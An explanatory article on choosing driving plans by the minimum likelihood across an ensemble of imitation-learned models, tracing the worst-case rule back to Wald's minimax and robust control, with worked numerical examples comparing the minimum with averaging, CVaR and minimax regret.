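# Planning with the minimum likelihood across an ensemble of models, and its roots in robust control

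## Choosing a plan when several models disagree

Planning with the minimum likelihood is a rule for choosing a plan when several learned models score the same options differently. Each model scores each candidate plan by how likely an expert would be to follow it in the present situation. The planner, such as the software that steers a self-driving car, takes each plan's lowest score and follows the plan whose lowest score is highest. A very low score from one model can therefore rule out a plan that the other models score highly.

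Maximin, the rule of picking the option with the best worst case, is much older than machine learning. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) brought it to learned driving under the name Robust Imitative Planning in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* The main alternative to maximin is averaging the models' scores, which lets a high score from one model make up for a low score from another.

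### Scoring a plan by its likelihood

The method starts from imitation learning, in which a model learns from recordings of an expert, without needing a hand-written reward for good driving. Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018) built a driving planner this way in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*. In their system, a plan (or trajectory) is a list of the car's next 40 positions on the ground, a tenth of a second apart. A neural network takes in a laser scan of the scene, the car's recent positions and the state of the traffic light, and returns a probability density over plans. It computes a density for each position given the positions before it, and the product of the 40 densities is the plan's likelihood. Training adjusts the network to give high likelihoods to the plans the expert drove.

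A plan can have a high likelihood without taking the car where it needs to go, so Rhinehart and colleagues add a goal term, which is large for plans that end near a chosen destination. The planner searches for the plan with the highest sum of log-likelihood and goal term, and a simple controller turns that plan into steering, throttle and braking. The likelihood is a probability density, so it can exceed 1 and its value depends on the unit of length. It is therefore useful mainly for comparisons within one scene.

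Many planners still score a large set of candidate plans and follow the best one. *SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,024 paths with 256 speed profiles to form about 262,000 candidates, discards most of them after a rough first pass, and scores the rest more carefully. The scores in such planners often mix closeness to human driving with safety and traffic rules, so they are not pure likelihoods, but the problem of combining several scorers still arises. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) train four path scorers with different data and random seeds, and average them before the planner picks a path.

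### Why a single model can mislead

The density over plans must add up to 1 in every scene, so some plan always has the highest likelihood, even at a roundabout that looks like nothing in the training data. On a familiar street, the training data determine which plan that should be, but at the roundabout they may determine very little. The most likely plan there could be a sensible curve or a straight line across the central island, and its likelihood doesn't show which.

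A separate density model that flags unfamiliar scenes by their low likelihood is an unreliable way to catch the problem earlier. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes a well-known case in which models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to pictures of the kind they were trained on. Part of the explanation is that density is probability per unit of volume, so a very thin region can have an enormous density and still hold almost no probability, as Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) show in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, still treats the failure as common in normalizing flows, the family of models that Rhinehart and colleagues used for their plans.

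A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. The released version of the planner that Jain and colleagues build on scores 90.8 out of 100 on ordinary recorded scenes. Their frozen copy of it scores 41.2 on a harder test, which adds simulated situations that the planner's own driving could lead to. The drop is large, though it somewhat overstates the loss of skill because the harder test multiplies each scene's score by the average score of its simulated follow-ups.

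Two models trained on the same data can make different mistakes. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In their simplest example, an epidemic, infections at first grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the duration of infectiousness, and early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with a duration of ten days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with a duration of two days. The two settings fit the early data equally well, yet in the standard equations the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with under 5%.

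Neural networks show the same pattern on a large scale. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. All had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in unusual settings, pairs of these classifiers disagreed on 51% of the images. They disagreed on 16% of all ImageNet images and on 24.5% of those in classes that also occur in ObjectNet, which is the fairer comparison. Some of the increase must come from the classifiers being wrong more often, since two wrong answers can differ from each other. That hardly matters for a planner, because the seed can still determine a model's output on inputs unlike its training data.

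### Ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

This is the reason for using an ensemble, which is a set of models trained for the same task with different random seeds or different samples of the data. The data were probably enough to determine a plan's score if the models score it similarly, but probably not if their scores are far apart. Filos and colleagues measure this spread by the variance of the plan's log-likelihood across the ensemble.

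The spread across the models represents epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right. More data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the outcome itself, which remains even when the right model is known. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Nobody can predict whether a fair coin will land heads or tails. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up. In driving, an expert at a junction may turn left on some days and right on others. This variation is aleatoric, and a good model spreads its density over both turns. Uncertainty about whether experts ever cross this kind of junction at speed is epistemic, because there is an answer but the model's data may be insufficient to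 determine it.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate cleanly. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the two terms are used for too many distinct quantities, with different papers defining epistemic uncertainty by density, by information or by variance. The usual estimates also overlap. *Position* (2025), a paper about uncertainty in language-model agents, reports that measures of aleatoric uncertainty detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as measures of epistemic uncertainty do, although this should be a task for epistemic measures. Variance across an ensemble is best read as an incomplete sign of missing knowledge, because models that share their data and design can also share their errors. D'Amour and colleagues note that changing the seed explores only some of the models that the data would allow.

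Hüllermeier and Waegeman raise the more basic question of whether the source of an agent's uncertainty matters if the agent has to act now and cannot wait or ask. Bayesians often argue that it doesn't, and that the agent should weight each model by its credibility and choose a plan using the weighted average. Using the minimum rule amounts to rejecting that argument, since the rule treats disagreement between models as a reason for caution in its own right.

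### Three plans and three rules

Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane. Plan A overtakes it at once, plan B edges out slowly, and plan C waits behind it. All three serve the goal equally well, so only the likelihoods count. An ensemble of three models gives these densities:

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: overtake | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.01 | **0.57** | 0.19 | 0.01 |
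| B: edge out | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.42 | **0.28** | 0.06 |
| C: wait | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.20** |

An aggregation operator turns a plan's K scores, one from each model, into a single score. Each of the three operators in the table picks a different plan.

The arithmetic mean adds the densities and divides by K. It picks A because two high densities outweigh the low one from model 3. If model 3's density for A fell from 0.01 to zero, the mean would barely change.

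The geometric mean multiplies the densities and takes the K-th root, which ranks plans the same way as averaging their log-likelihoods. Ratios matter on the log scale, so A's drop from 0.80 to 0.01, a factor of 80, is enough to rule it out, while B's drop by a factor of ten is not. Filos and colleagues call this operator "model averaging" and connect it with Bayesian decision theory. The name can be confusing because the textbook Bayesian prediction averages the densities themselves, which is the arithmetic mean.

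The minimum picks C. It gives the same answer on densities and on log-likelihoods, since taking logarithms doesn't change which of two numbers is smaller. The averages lack this property, and so do some softer versions of the minimum, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. Averaging the worst two of three scores picks A with densities, and C, just ahead of B, with log-likelihoods.

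Plan C also shows that a plan can have a low likelihood without the models disagreeing about it. All three models give it 0.20, reflecting that experts sometimes wait behind a van but more often do not. The variance of its log-likelihood across the ensemble is therefore zero, compared with 1.2 for plan B and 4.4 for plan A.

### One formula for all three

The three operators belong to a single family, the power means. For positive numbers a₁ to a_K, the power mean of order r is

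```
M_r = ( (a₁^r + a₂^r + ... + a_K^r) / K )^(1/r)
```

for any r other than zero. With r = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As r approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean, which fills the gap at zero, and as r falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. At the other end, plus infinity gives the maximum, the most optimistic choice available. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, describe r as an optimism parameter. Lowering it always lowers the mean, unless all the numbers are equal, because the small numbers gain influence.

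Razafindralambo and colleagues rescale each mean to make it a proper density again. A planner choosing among plans in one scene can skip this step, because dividing every plan's score by the same constant does not change the plans' ranking.

In the example, the planner already chooses the cautious plan, C, at order r = −1, the harmonic mean, which gives A 0.03, B 0.15 and C 0.20. As r falls, the choice changes from A to B at about r = 0.28 and from B to C at about r = −0.5. Any lower order gives the same choice as the minimum, which is the limit as r goes to minus infinity. With other numbers the changes would happen at different orders, but the scale is still continuous, so a designer who finds the minimum too cautious can use a higher r.

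### Combining scores before choosing

A planner could also give each model one vote, cast for the plan it rates highest. In the example, models 1 and 2 rate A highest and model 3 rates C highest, so A wins by two votes to one. Voting discards information about how poorly a model rates the other plans. A would win whether model 3 gave it a density of 0.01, as it does here, or 0.19.

A simple majority vote counts only first choices, so plan B gets no votes, although the geometric mean selects it. Ranking every plan does not make the cautious choice win either. With two points for a first place and one for a second, A gets four points, B three and C two. *Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory* (2019) compares majority voting, rank voting and averaging for agents that learn from rewards, treating the models like voters in an election.

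This matters more in an example from Filos and colleagues, where two of the three models each rank a different catastrophic plan first. Combining the scores before choosing selects a third plan, which is safe. The example is an illustration, not an experiment, but it shows that looking only at each model's top-ranked plan can miss a good compromise. OATML (2020), the Oxford research group behind the work, summarises the procedure as a loop of "evaluate", "aggregate" and "plan", in that order. Voting is also hard to apply to driving because plans vary continuously, so two models will seldom rank exactly the same plan first. Averaging the top-ranked plans does not solve this, since the average of a swerve to the left and a swerve to the right goes straight ahead.

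A little evidence from reinforcement learning suggests that combining scores before choosing a plan works better. In *Bag of Policies for Distributional Deep Exploration* (2023), agents that averaged their action distributions and then picked the best action scored higher and behaved more steadily than agents that let each part of the ensemble vote. The paper reports this as an observation from practice. Because the better method used an average, the result supports combining scores early but doesn't show whether the minimum is the right way to combine them.

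### What caution buys and what it costs

Suppose model 3 is right, perhaps because a cyclist is coming the other way and only model 3 learned to give weight to a shape that small. The arithmetic mean then chooses a plan with a true density of 0.01, a twentieth of the density of waiting. The geometric mean chooses a better plan, with a density of 0.06, but that plan also takes the car out into the road. The minimum rule chooses waiting, which is the best of the three plans.

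Now suppose that model 3 is merely badly trained and the road is clear. The average density under the two good models is 0.85 for overtaking, 0.60 for edging out and 0.20 for waiting. The minimum rule still selects waiting, so the car sits behind a parked van, following a plan whose likelihood is about three quarters lower than that of overtaking. Giving up performance in likely cases to protect against unlikely ones is usually called conservatism.

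Whether waiting is best depends on how much the planner trusts model 3. Let p be the probability that model 3 is right, with the rest split evenly between the other two. A planner that maximizes expected density overtakes until p reaches about 0.77, waits above that, and never edges out. A planner that maximizes expected log-likelihood, which penalizes very low values more heavily, overtakes only up to about 0.16, edges out from there to about 0.48, and waits above that. When p is one third, the three models are trusted equally, and the two criteria choose the same plans as the arithmetic and geometric means, respectively.

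The minimum rule does not use p, so the planner waits behind the van whether model 3 has an even chance of being right or a one-in-a-thousand chance. This is attractive when nobody can estimate p, as is often the case in an unfamiliar scene. But it also lets the most pessimistic model rule out a plan, whether or not its pessimism is justified. Overconfident models are a particular danger. Suppose a model predicts one coordinate of the car's position with a normal distribution. If its standard deviation is one metre, a plan that passes one metre from the predicted position gets a density of 0.24. If poor training has shrunk the standard deviation to 20 centimetres, the same plan gets less than 0.00001. Under the minimum rule, the overconfident model would rule out nearly every plan but its own.

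Adding a model to the ensemble may reveal a danger that the others missed, but a badly trained model can also lower a good plan's minimum likelihood, and the other models cannot raise it. If each model has an independent 5% chance of being badly trained, an ensemble of three has a 14% chance of containing at least one bad model, and an ensemble of ten has a 40% chance.

Neither density nor its logarithm measures harm. Experts seldom stop to let a duck cross, so stopping has a low likelihood, but that does not make it dangerous. The minimum rule improves safety only to the extent that plans scored very low by some model also end badly, and only if at least one plan remains that every model scores tolerably. If both conditions hold and a mistake would be disastrous, even a small p may justify waiting behind the van. Otherwise, the planner is more cautious on every trip for little benefit. The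 main question is therefore when protection against the most pessimistic model justifies the extra caution, and answering it requires evidence from real ensembles.

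## Where the worst-case rule comes from: Wald and robust control

The minimum rule applies an older worst-case principle, which Abraham Wald introduced to statistics in 1939 and control engineers adopted about forty years later. Machine learning papers sometimes cite Wald's 1939 article as the source of robust control, which conflates two histories. Wald studied how to draw conclusions from data, while the engineers wanted to keep a machine stable when their mathematical model of it was wrong. Both fields compare options by their worst cases and share a simple guarantee.

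### Wald's minimax

The 1939 article gave estimation and hypothesis testing a common framework. According to *Abraham Wald* (Schneeweiss, 2005), it already contained the main concepts of statistical decision theory, though some had different names then. A loss measures how bad a decision is in a given state of the world. The risk of a procedure is its expected loss over the possible data. A procedure has one risk for each possible state of the world, much as a plan has one score for each model. A Bayes solution minimises a weighted average of these risks, and a minimax solution minimises the largest.

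A textbook example of minimax is estimating a coin's probability of heads from 100 tosses, with squared error as the loss. The obvious estimate is the share of heads, whose risk is largest for a fair coin, at 0.0025. The minimax estimate adds five imaginary heads and five imaginary tails before taking the share. Its risk is about 0.0021 for every coin, so the worst case improves by 17%. But for a coin that lands heads one time in ten, the risk more than doubles, from 0.0009 to 0.0021. The plain share has the lower risk for any coin whose probability of heads is below about 0.29 or above about 0.71.

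Wald later connected the worst-case rule to game theory. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) proves theorems about two-person games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and uses them to show that minimax solutions exist under weak conditions. In his 1950 book of the same title, Wald treats the decision problem as such a game. The statistician picks a procedure, and an opponent, usually called nature, picks the truth that makes the procedure's risk largest. The opponent is only a device for finding the largest risk, so using the rule doesn't require believing that nature is hostile.

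### The guarantee and its condition

The guarantee is easiest to see with scores, where higher is better. Let J(a, m) be the score of option a if model m is true, and let U be the uncertainty set, the collection of models against which the decision is meant to hold up. Maximin picks the option a* that achieves

```
v = max over a of ( min over m in U of J(a, m) )
```

Suppose that the true model m* is in U. Then

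```
J(a*, m*)  ≥  min over m in U of J(a*, m)  =  v
```

The inequality holds because the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any one member, and the equality is the definition of a*. So the true score of the chosen option is at least v, and no other option has a higher guaranteed minimum. The argument needs no probabilities. If the scores are densities, it also holds when the true density is a weighted average of the ensemble's densities, whatever the weights, because a weighted average cannot be less than the smallest number in it. Averaging the scores gives no such guarantee, because a high score from a wrong model can raise an option's average far above its true score.

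If m* is outside U, the argument no longer puts a lower limit on the true score of a*. A weaker guarantee still holds if that score is within ε of the score of a* under some model in U, in which case it is at least v − ε. If the models in an ensemble share their errors, there is little reason to expect them to be this close in an unfamiliar scene. Adding models makes U more likely to contain m*, but it can only lower v or leave it unchanged. Even when the guarantee holds, it is useless if v is low enough to permit a disaster.

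### Why control engineers turned to the worst case

By the 1970s, a leading approach to automatic control was to minimise the average cost. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, the designer assumes a linear model of the system with random noise and a cost that grows with the square of the errors. The controller estimates the system's state from noisy measurements and acts on the estimate. If the model is right, no other controller has a lower expected cost.

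Engineers knew that a simpler version of the LQG controller, with perfect measurements of the state, stays stable even when the actuator has only half the strength that the model assumes. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the full LQG controller has no guaranteed stability margin.

The proof is a counterexample with two state variables. Let f be the optimal gain of the controller and d the optimal gain of the estimator, and suppose that the real actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes. The system can be stable only if both of these hold:

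```
1 + (1 − m) d f > 0
d + f − 4 + 2 (m − 1) d f > 0
```

The gain f equals 2 + √(4 + q), where q is the designer's weight on errors in the state, and d has the same form with the strength of the noise in place of q. If q and the noise strength are both 60, both gains are 10, and the system is stable only if m lies between 0.92 and 1.01. An actuator 1% stronger than expected makes the system unstable, and larger values of q and the noise strength can make the margin arbitrarily small. LQG averages over the noise but gives no weight to any other model of the system.

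Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, objected to another assumption of the standard theory, that the designer knows the power spectrum of the disturbance. In audio design, for example, the disturbance is often one of many narrow-band signals between 20 and 20,000 hertz, and the designer does not know which. Zames therefore allowed the disturbance to be any member of a set. The controlled system, called the plant, could likewise be any member of a "ball" of possible plants around a nominal one, and the purpose of feedback was to shrink that ball.

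This approach became H-infinity control, after a space of mathematical functions. Kwakernaak (1993), in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*, explains it with a simple feedback loop. If P describes the plant's response at each frequency and C the controller's, the loop multiplies a disturbance by the sensitivity

```
S = 1 / (1 + P C)
```

The designer chooses C to make the peak of |S| over all frequencies as small as possible, usually after weighting the frequencies by importance. The square of this peak is the largest factor by which the loop can multiply a disturbance's energy. Minimising the peak therefore minimises the amplification of the worst disturbance, which is a pure tone at the frequency where the peak occurs.

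Kwakernaak describes this as a game between the designer and nature. Zames and Francis (1983) had already used the word "minimax" in the title of *Feedback, minimax sensitivity, and optimal robustness*. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, under *Statistical game*, describes a modern version of Wald's games as central to H-infinity control. Robust control thus descends from Wald's work through game theory, and a citation to his 1939 article is best read as a citation for the minimax principle.

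The same peak measures how much model error the loop can tolerate. Let T = 1 − S for the nominal model, and suppose the model's relative error at each frequency is at most W. Under mild conditions, the loop is stable for every plant within this bound exactly when |W T| is below 1 at every frequency. At a frequency where |T| is 2, for example, the relative error can be anything below 50%.

Kwakernaak warns that the bound in this test can admit plants that could never occur. If all the uncertainty comes from a single parameter, W has to be large enough to cover its effect, but it then covers many other changes too, so a sound design may fail the test. The shape of the uncertainty set causes this conservatism. Kwakernaak also warns that robustness is a poor goal on its own. If the plant is stable without control, switching the controller off makes T zero and the loop perfectly robust, but leaves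 the plant uncontrolled. Similarly, a planner that optimizes only for its worst case can stand still whenever that is acceptable under every model.

### A controller for two possible systems

The difference between averaging and minimax shows up in a system with one variable. Let x be the distance from a target, and let it change according to

```
x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t),    with u(t) = −k x(t)
```

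Each step multiplies x by a − k. The distance shrinks to zero if this factor is between −1 and 1, and grows without limit if its size exceeds 1. The designer must fix k in advance, knowing only that a is 1.0 with probability 0.9 and 2.5 with probability 0.1.

One approach minimises the expected squared error after one step, 0.9(1.0 − k)² + 0.1(2.5 − k)². The best k is then the average value of a, 1.15. If a is 1.0, x shrinks to less than 1% of its starting value in three steps. If a is 2.5, x is multiplied by 1.35 at each step and reaches about twenty times its starting value after ten.

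The minimax choice of k is 1.75, halfway between the two values of a. The factor is then −0.75 or 0.75, so the system is stable in both cases. But in the likely case, this controller needs 17 steps to do what the other controller did in three.

Averaging can account for rare disasters if the designer averages the total squared error over all time instead. For a stable factor this total is x(0)² / (1 − (a − k)²), and for an unstable one it is infinite. Even a small chance of an infinite total makes the average infinite, so this average rules out every k that is unstable for either value of a. The problem with k = 1.15 therefore comes from averaging only the error after one step, which does not show that later errors will grow.

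| Rule | k | Factor if a = 1.0 | Factor if a = 2.5 | Expected total cost, in units of x(0)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average one-step error | 1.15 | −0.15 | 1.35 | infinite |
| Average total error | 1.63 | −0.63 | 0.87 | 1.90 |
| Minimax | 1.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 2.29 |

A designer who averages the total error over all steps gets a stable system and an expected cost about 17% below that of minimax. This designer would still choose a stable system if the probability of a = 2.5 were one in a thousand, though k would then fall to about 1.52. The minimax choice doesn't depend on the probability. It is also the same whether the designer counts one step or all of them, because both costs rise with the size of a − k. The geometric mean of likelihoods resembles the average of total error in that a single model can rule out a plan, in this case by giving it a density close to zero.

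### Robust Markov decision processes

Planning usually involves a series of decisions, and the standard model for that is a Markov decision process. In each state the agent chooses an action, receives a reward, and moves to a next state with probabilities that depend on the state and the action. Dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backwards, computing the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow. The robust version replaces the known probabilities P with an uncertainty set U(s, a) for each state s and action a:

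```
V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′) ]
```

Here r is the reward, γ is a discount factor below 1, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The basic results come from two 2005 papers, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. Leurent, Efimov and Maillard (2020) note in *Robust-Adaptive Control of Linear Systems* that dynamic programming carries over to the robust problem only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the imaginary opponent may choose the probabilities for each state and action separately, without having to use one model throughout.

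Rectangular sets make the computation easy but can be very pessimistic. Suppose a route crosses two junctions, each of which takes 2 minutes when clear and 10 when jammed. One of two models predicts a jam only at the first junction, and the other predicts a jam only at the second, so the route takes 12 minutes under both. In a rectangular set, the opponent can jam both junctions, for a total of 20 minutes. A planner using that set would prefer a 15-minute detour, even though the direct route is faster under both models.

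Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Multi-Environment POMDPs* by holding the model fixed over time. They start with a finite set of models, such as those of several experts who disagree about how to protect an endangered bird. Rather than rank the experts, they look for a single policy whose worst expected reward across the models is as high as possible. They warn that the models must express rewards on a common scale, or an expert who uses large numbers can have too much influence on the result. An overconfident density model can likewise have too much influence under the minimum rule.

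The minimum rule for plans also holds the model fixed, since it compares the likelihoods that the models assign to the whole plan. The rectangular version would multiply the lowest densities at each step. Its score for a plan could never be higher than the minimum rule's, and it would be lower if each model assigned a low density to a different step.

### The worst case of what?

Robust control and robust decision processes take the worst case over outcomes, such as the energy of an error or the total reward. The minimum rule in imitation learning instead takes it over likelihoods of expert behaviour. If the expert's true density is in the ensemble, the chosen plan's true density is at least v. The plan is therefore at least that typical of an expert, but it could still end in a collision.

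A further assumption about the experts connects the two. Suppose that in the present scene an expert would crash with probability at most ε, and that the plan alone determines whether there is a crash. The plans that lead to a crash and have a true density of at least v then occupy a volume of at most ε/v in the space of plans, because their total probability is at least v times their volume and at most ε. A higher v lowers this limit, but the chosen plan could still be one of them. The assumption is also weakest where the planner most needs it. If the car has drifted into a position that no careful driver gets into, it is unclear what an expert would do there or how often the expert would crash.

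Robust control doesn't need this step because its score already measures what the designer cares about. However, the designer must specify a cost or reward function and a model of how the world responds to each action. Imitation learning doesn't need a reward function, but its guarantee is only about resemblance to experts.

### From averaging to the minimum

A game with an adversary who must pay for pessimism connects the averages to the minimum. Let q_k be the density that model k gives to a plan, and ℓ_k its logarithm. The planner starts with equal weights, 1/K for each model. The adversary replaces them with weights p_k that add up to 1, trying to make the plan's expected log-likelihood as low as possible. For this the adversary pays λ times the relative entropy between the new weights and the equal ones:

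```
D(p) = Σ p_k log(K p_k)
```

D is zero if the weights stay equal. It reaches its maximum, log K, if one model gets all the weight. The plan's score is the result of the adversary's best effort:

```
score = min over p of [ Σ p_k ℓ_k + λ D(p) ]
```

To solve this, define

```
Z = (1/K) Σ exp(−ℓ_k / λ)     and     p*_k = exp(−ℓ_k / λ) / (K Z)
```

The p*_k are positive and add up to 1, so they are possible weights. Solving the second definition for ℓ_k and substituting it into the quantity in brackets gives

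```
Σ p_k ℓ_k + λ D(p) = λ Σ p_k log(p_k / p*_k) − λ log Z
```

The sum on the right is the relative entropy between p and p*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal, so the adversary's best choice is p* and the score is −λ log Z. Since ℓ_k is the logarithm of q_k, exp(−ℓ_k/λ) is q_k raised to the power −1/λ. Writing r for −1/λ turns the score into

```
score = log [ ( (q_1^r + ... + q_K^r) / K )^(1/r) ]
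```

This is the logarithm of the power mean of order r, and power means include all three operators from the delivery van example. The order is negative for every positive λ. When λ is very large, the adversary leaves the weights almost equal and the score approaches the geometric mean. As λ falls to zero, the penalty for unequal weights disappears, so the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest-scoring model and the score becomes the minimum. In the van example, the planner starts choosing to wait once λ is below about 2.

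In this game, the softer rule keeps a weaker form of the maximin guarantee if the true model is in the ensemble. The adversary can put all the weight on the true model, which adds a penalty of λ log K. Because the score is the lowest total the adversary can reach, it is at most the true log-likelihood plus λ log K. The power mean of the densities is therefore at most K^λ times the true density. With three models, that factor is 3 at order −1 and about 1.12 at order −10. There is no such bound at the geometric mean.

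Control engineers use the same formula with costs in place of log-likelihoods and call it risk-sensitive control. It minimises λ log E[exp(cost/λ)], where E is the expected value, so very large costs get more weight than they would in a plain average. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use an adversary with an entropy penalty to describe people who have a model of the economy but don't fully trust it. A large λ represents strong trust in the model.

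### Two rivals: CVaR and minimax regret

CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of cases, also corresponds to an adversary who reweights the cases, but under a limit instead of a penalty. The adversary can raise the weight of any case to at most 1/α times its original weight. With α = 1, the weights cannot change and the result is the ordinary average. If α is no larger than the smallest original weight, the adversary can put all the weight on the worst case.

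Unlike minimax, CVaR uses the probabilities. In the control example, averaging the one-step squared error over the worst half of cases gives k = 1.3, which is still unstable if a is 2.5. Averaging over the worst fifth gives 1.75, the minimax value. The designer must choose α below 0.3 for the system to be stable in both cases, but can't find that threshold from the one-step error. In an ensemble of three equally weighted models, any α up to one third gives exactly the minimum, so a small ensemble limits how much milder CVaR can be.

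Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares options by their regret instead of their outcomes. An option's regret under a model is how far it falls short of the best option under that model, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. A model under which every option does badly therefore no longer dominates the choice for that reason alone. In the control example, the rule makes the same choice as before, because for either value of a, the right k would bring x to zero in one step, so the regret equals the cost.

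For the plans behind the van, minimax regret picks overtaking if the planner uses densities and edging out if it uses log-likelihoods. With log-likelihoods, removing overtaking from the candidates would switch the choice from edging out to waiting, even though overtaking would not have been chosen anyway. This matters for a planner that discards most of its candidates in a rough first pass, because discarding a plan could change the choice among the rest. Choosing by minimum likelihood avoids this problem because a plan's minimum depends only on that plan's own scores.

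### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian would ask why the designer in the control example should ignore the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A gain of 1.75 minimises the expected one-step error for someone who thinks the two values of a are equally likely. Minimax solutions are often Bayes solutions of this kind, for a "least favourable" prior, the set of beliefs that makes the problem hardest. In the coin example, that prior is equivalent to adding five imaginary heads and five imaginary tails to the data. The minimax designer therefore behaves like someone with definite beliefs, but these beliefs come from the table of losses and would be the same whatever the evidence about a.

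The economist John Harsanyi illustrated the objection with an example in 1975. Someone has to choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in another city, which requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, maximin recommends the dull job, however small the chance of a crash. Savage had given the Bayesian side a formal basis in 1954 by proving that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution.

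Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler replied in 1989 with a different set of conditions. They had in mind choices like one Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, and also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, because the first requires it to be below one third and the second above. But the choices fit someone who considers every possible mixture and judges each bet by its lowest chance of winning. The lowest chance is one third for red and zero for black, and two thirds for "black or yellow" and one third for "red or yellow".

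Gilboa and Schmeidler relaxed one of the usual conditions and added a preference for hedging against uncertainty. They proved that anyone who meets the new conditions maximises the lowest expected utility over some set of priors. Maximin can therefore be consistent behaviour for someone whose evidence does not determine a single prior.

The reply is strongest where the probabilities are unknown, and it does not support minimax in the control example or in Harsanyi's. In both examples the evidence supplies the probabilities, so the set contains only one prior and the lowest expected utility is the expected utility under that prior. The theorem also does not determine which set of priors a person should have. In an ensemble, the random seeds and data samples determine the set, and a separate argument is needed to show that these few models represent the possibilities the evidence leaves open.

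### Uncertainty sets that shrink

A planner that learns while it acts can become less cautious as it gathers data, which can settle part of this dispute. The control example has no noise, so a single step is enough to compute a = (x(1) − u(0)) / x(0). A controller could start with k = 1.75, set k to the true a after one step, and reach the target on the next. Caution would then hurt performance only in the first step. With noise, the set of plausible models shrinks more slowly.

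Leurent and colleagues build a planner on this principle for systems with partly known linear dynamics. At each step it computes a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, predicts the range of states the system could reach, and scores each plan by its worst reward within that range. They prove that this score is a lower bound on the plan's true worst case, as long as the parameters are in the region. If the system's movements are informative enough, the loss from uncertainty about the parameters falls roughly in proportion to (log N)/N after N observations. A constant loss remains because the planner always allows for sudden disturbances.

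In a first test, the task was to move an object to a goal among obstacles without knowing the friction. The robust planner never hit an obstacle in 100 simulations, and its return averaged 13.0, with a worst of 10.4. A planner that used its best estimate of the friction averaged 13.8, but it collided in 4% of runs and its worst return was 2.8. The collision figures alone are weak evidence, since a planner with a true collision rate of 3% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 100 runs without a collision.

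In the second test, a simulated car crossed an intersection without knowing where the other vehicles were heading. The robust planner kept a separate model for each route a vehicle might take and planned for the worst of them. It had no collisions and an average return of 7.1. A non-robust planner that picked the best-fitting route for each vehicle collided in 33% of runs and had a lower average return of 6.4. When given the true routes, the non-robust planner collided in 4% of runs and averaged 7.3.

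Choi and Li (2025), in *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions*, measure the benefit of shrinking the uncertainty set. In their simulation, an unmanned aircraft surveys 12 sites. Each site hides one of three known types of threat, and the best way to use the sensors depends on the type. The aircraft starts with all three types in each site's uncertainty set and always plans for the worst type in the set. After each observation, it updates the types' probabilities, removes types that have become too improbable, and settles on one type when its probability is high enough.

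They ran this adaptive planner 100 times for 2,000 steps, alongside one that never shrinks its sets and one that always trusts the most probable type:

| Planner | Reward from observations | Times exposed to a threat | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive robust | 5,882 | 39 | 9,861 |
| Fixed robust | 1,488 | 90 | 191 |
| Most probable type | 6,780 | 241 | −7,782 |

The fixed robust planner was exposed more than twice as often as the adaptive one and learned much less about the sites. Its permanent caution made it less safe because a planner must know a site's threat to choose the safest way to observe it. Choi and Li acknowledge that the simulation favours planners that identify the threats. The true threat type was also always among the three candidates. Like Leurent and colleagues, they compare the worst case with a single best guess, not with an average over the models, which is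 the more serious alternative.

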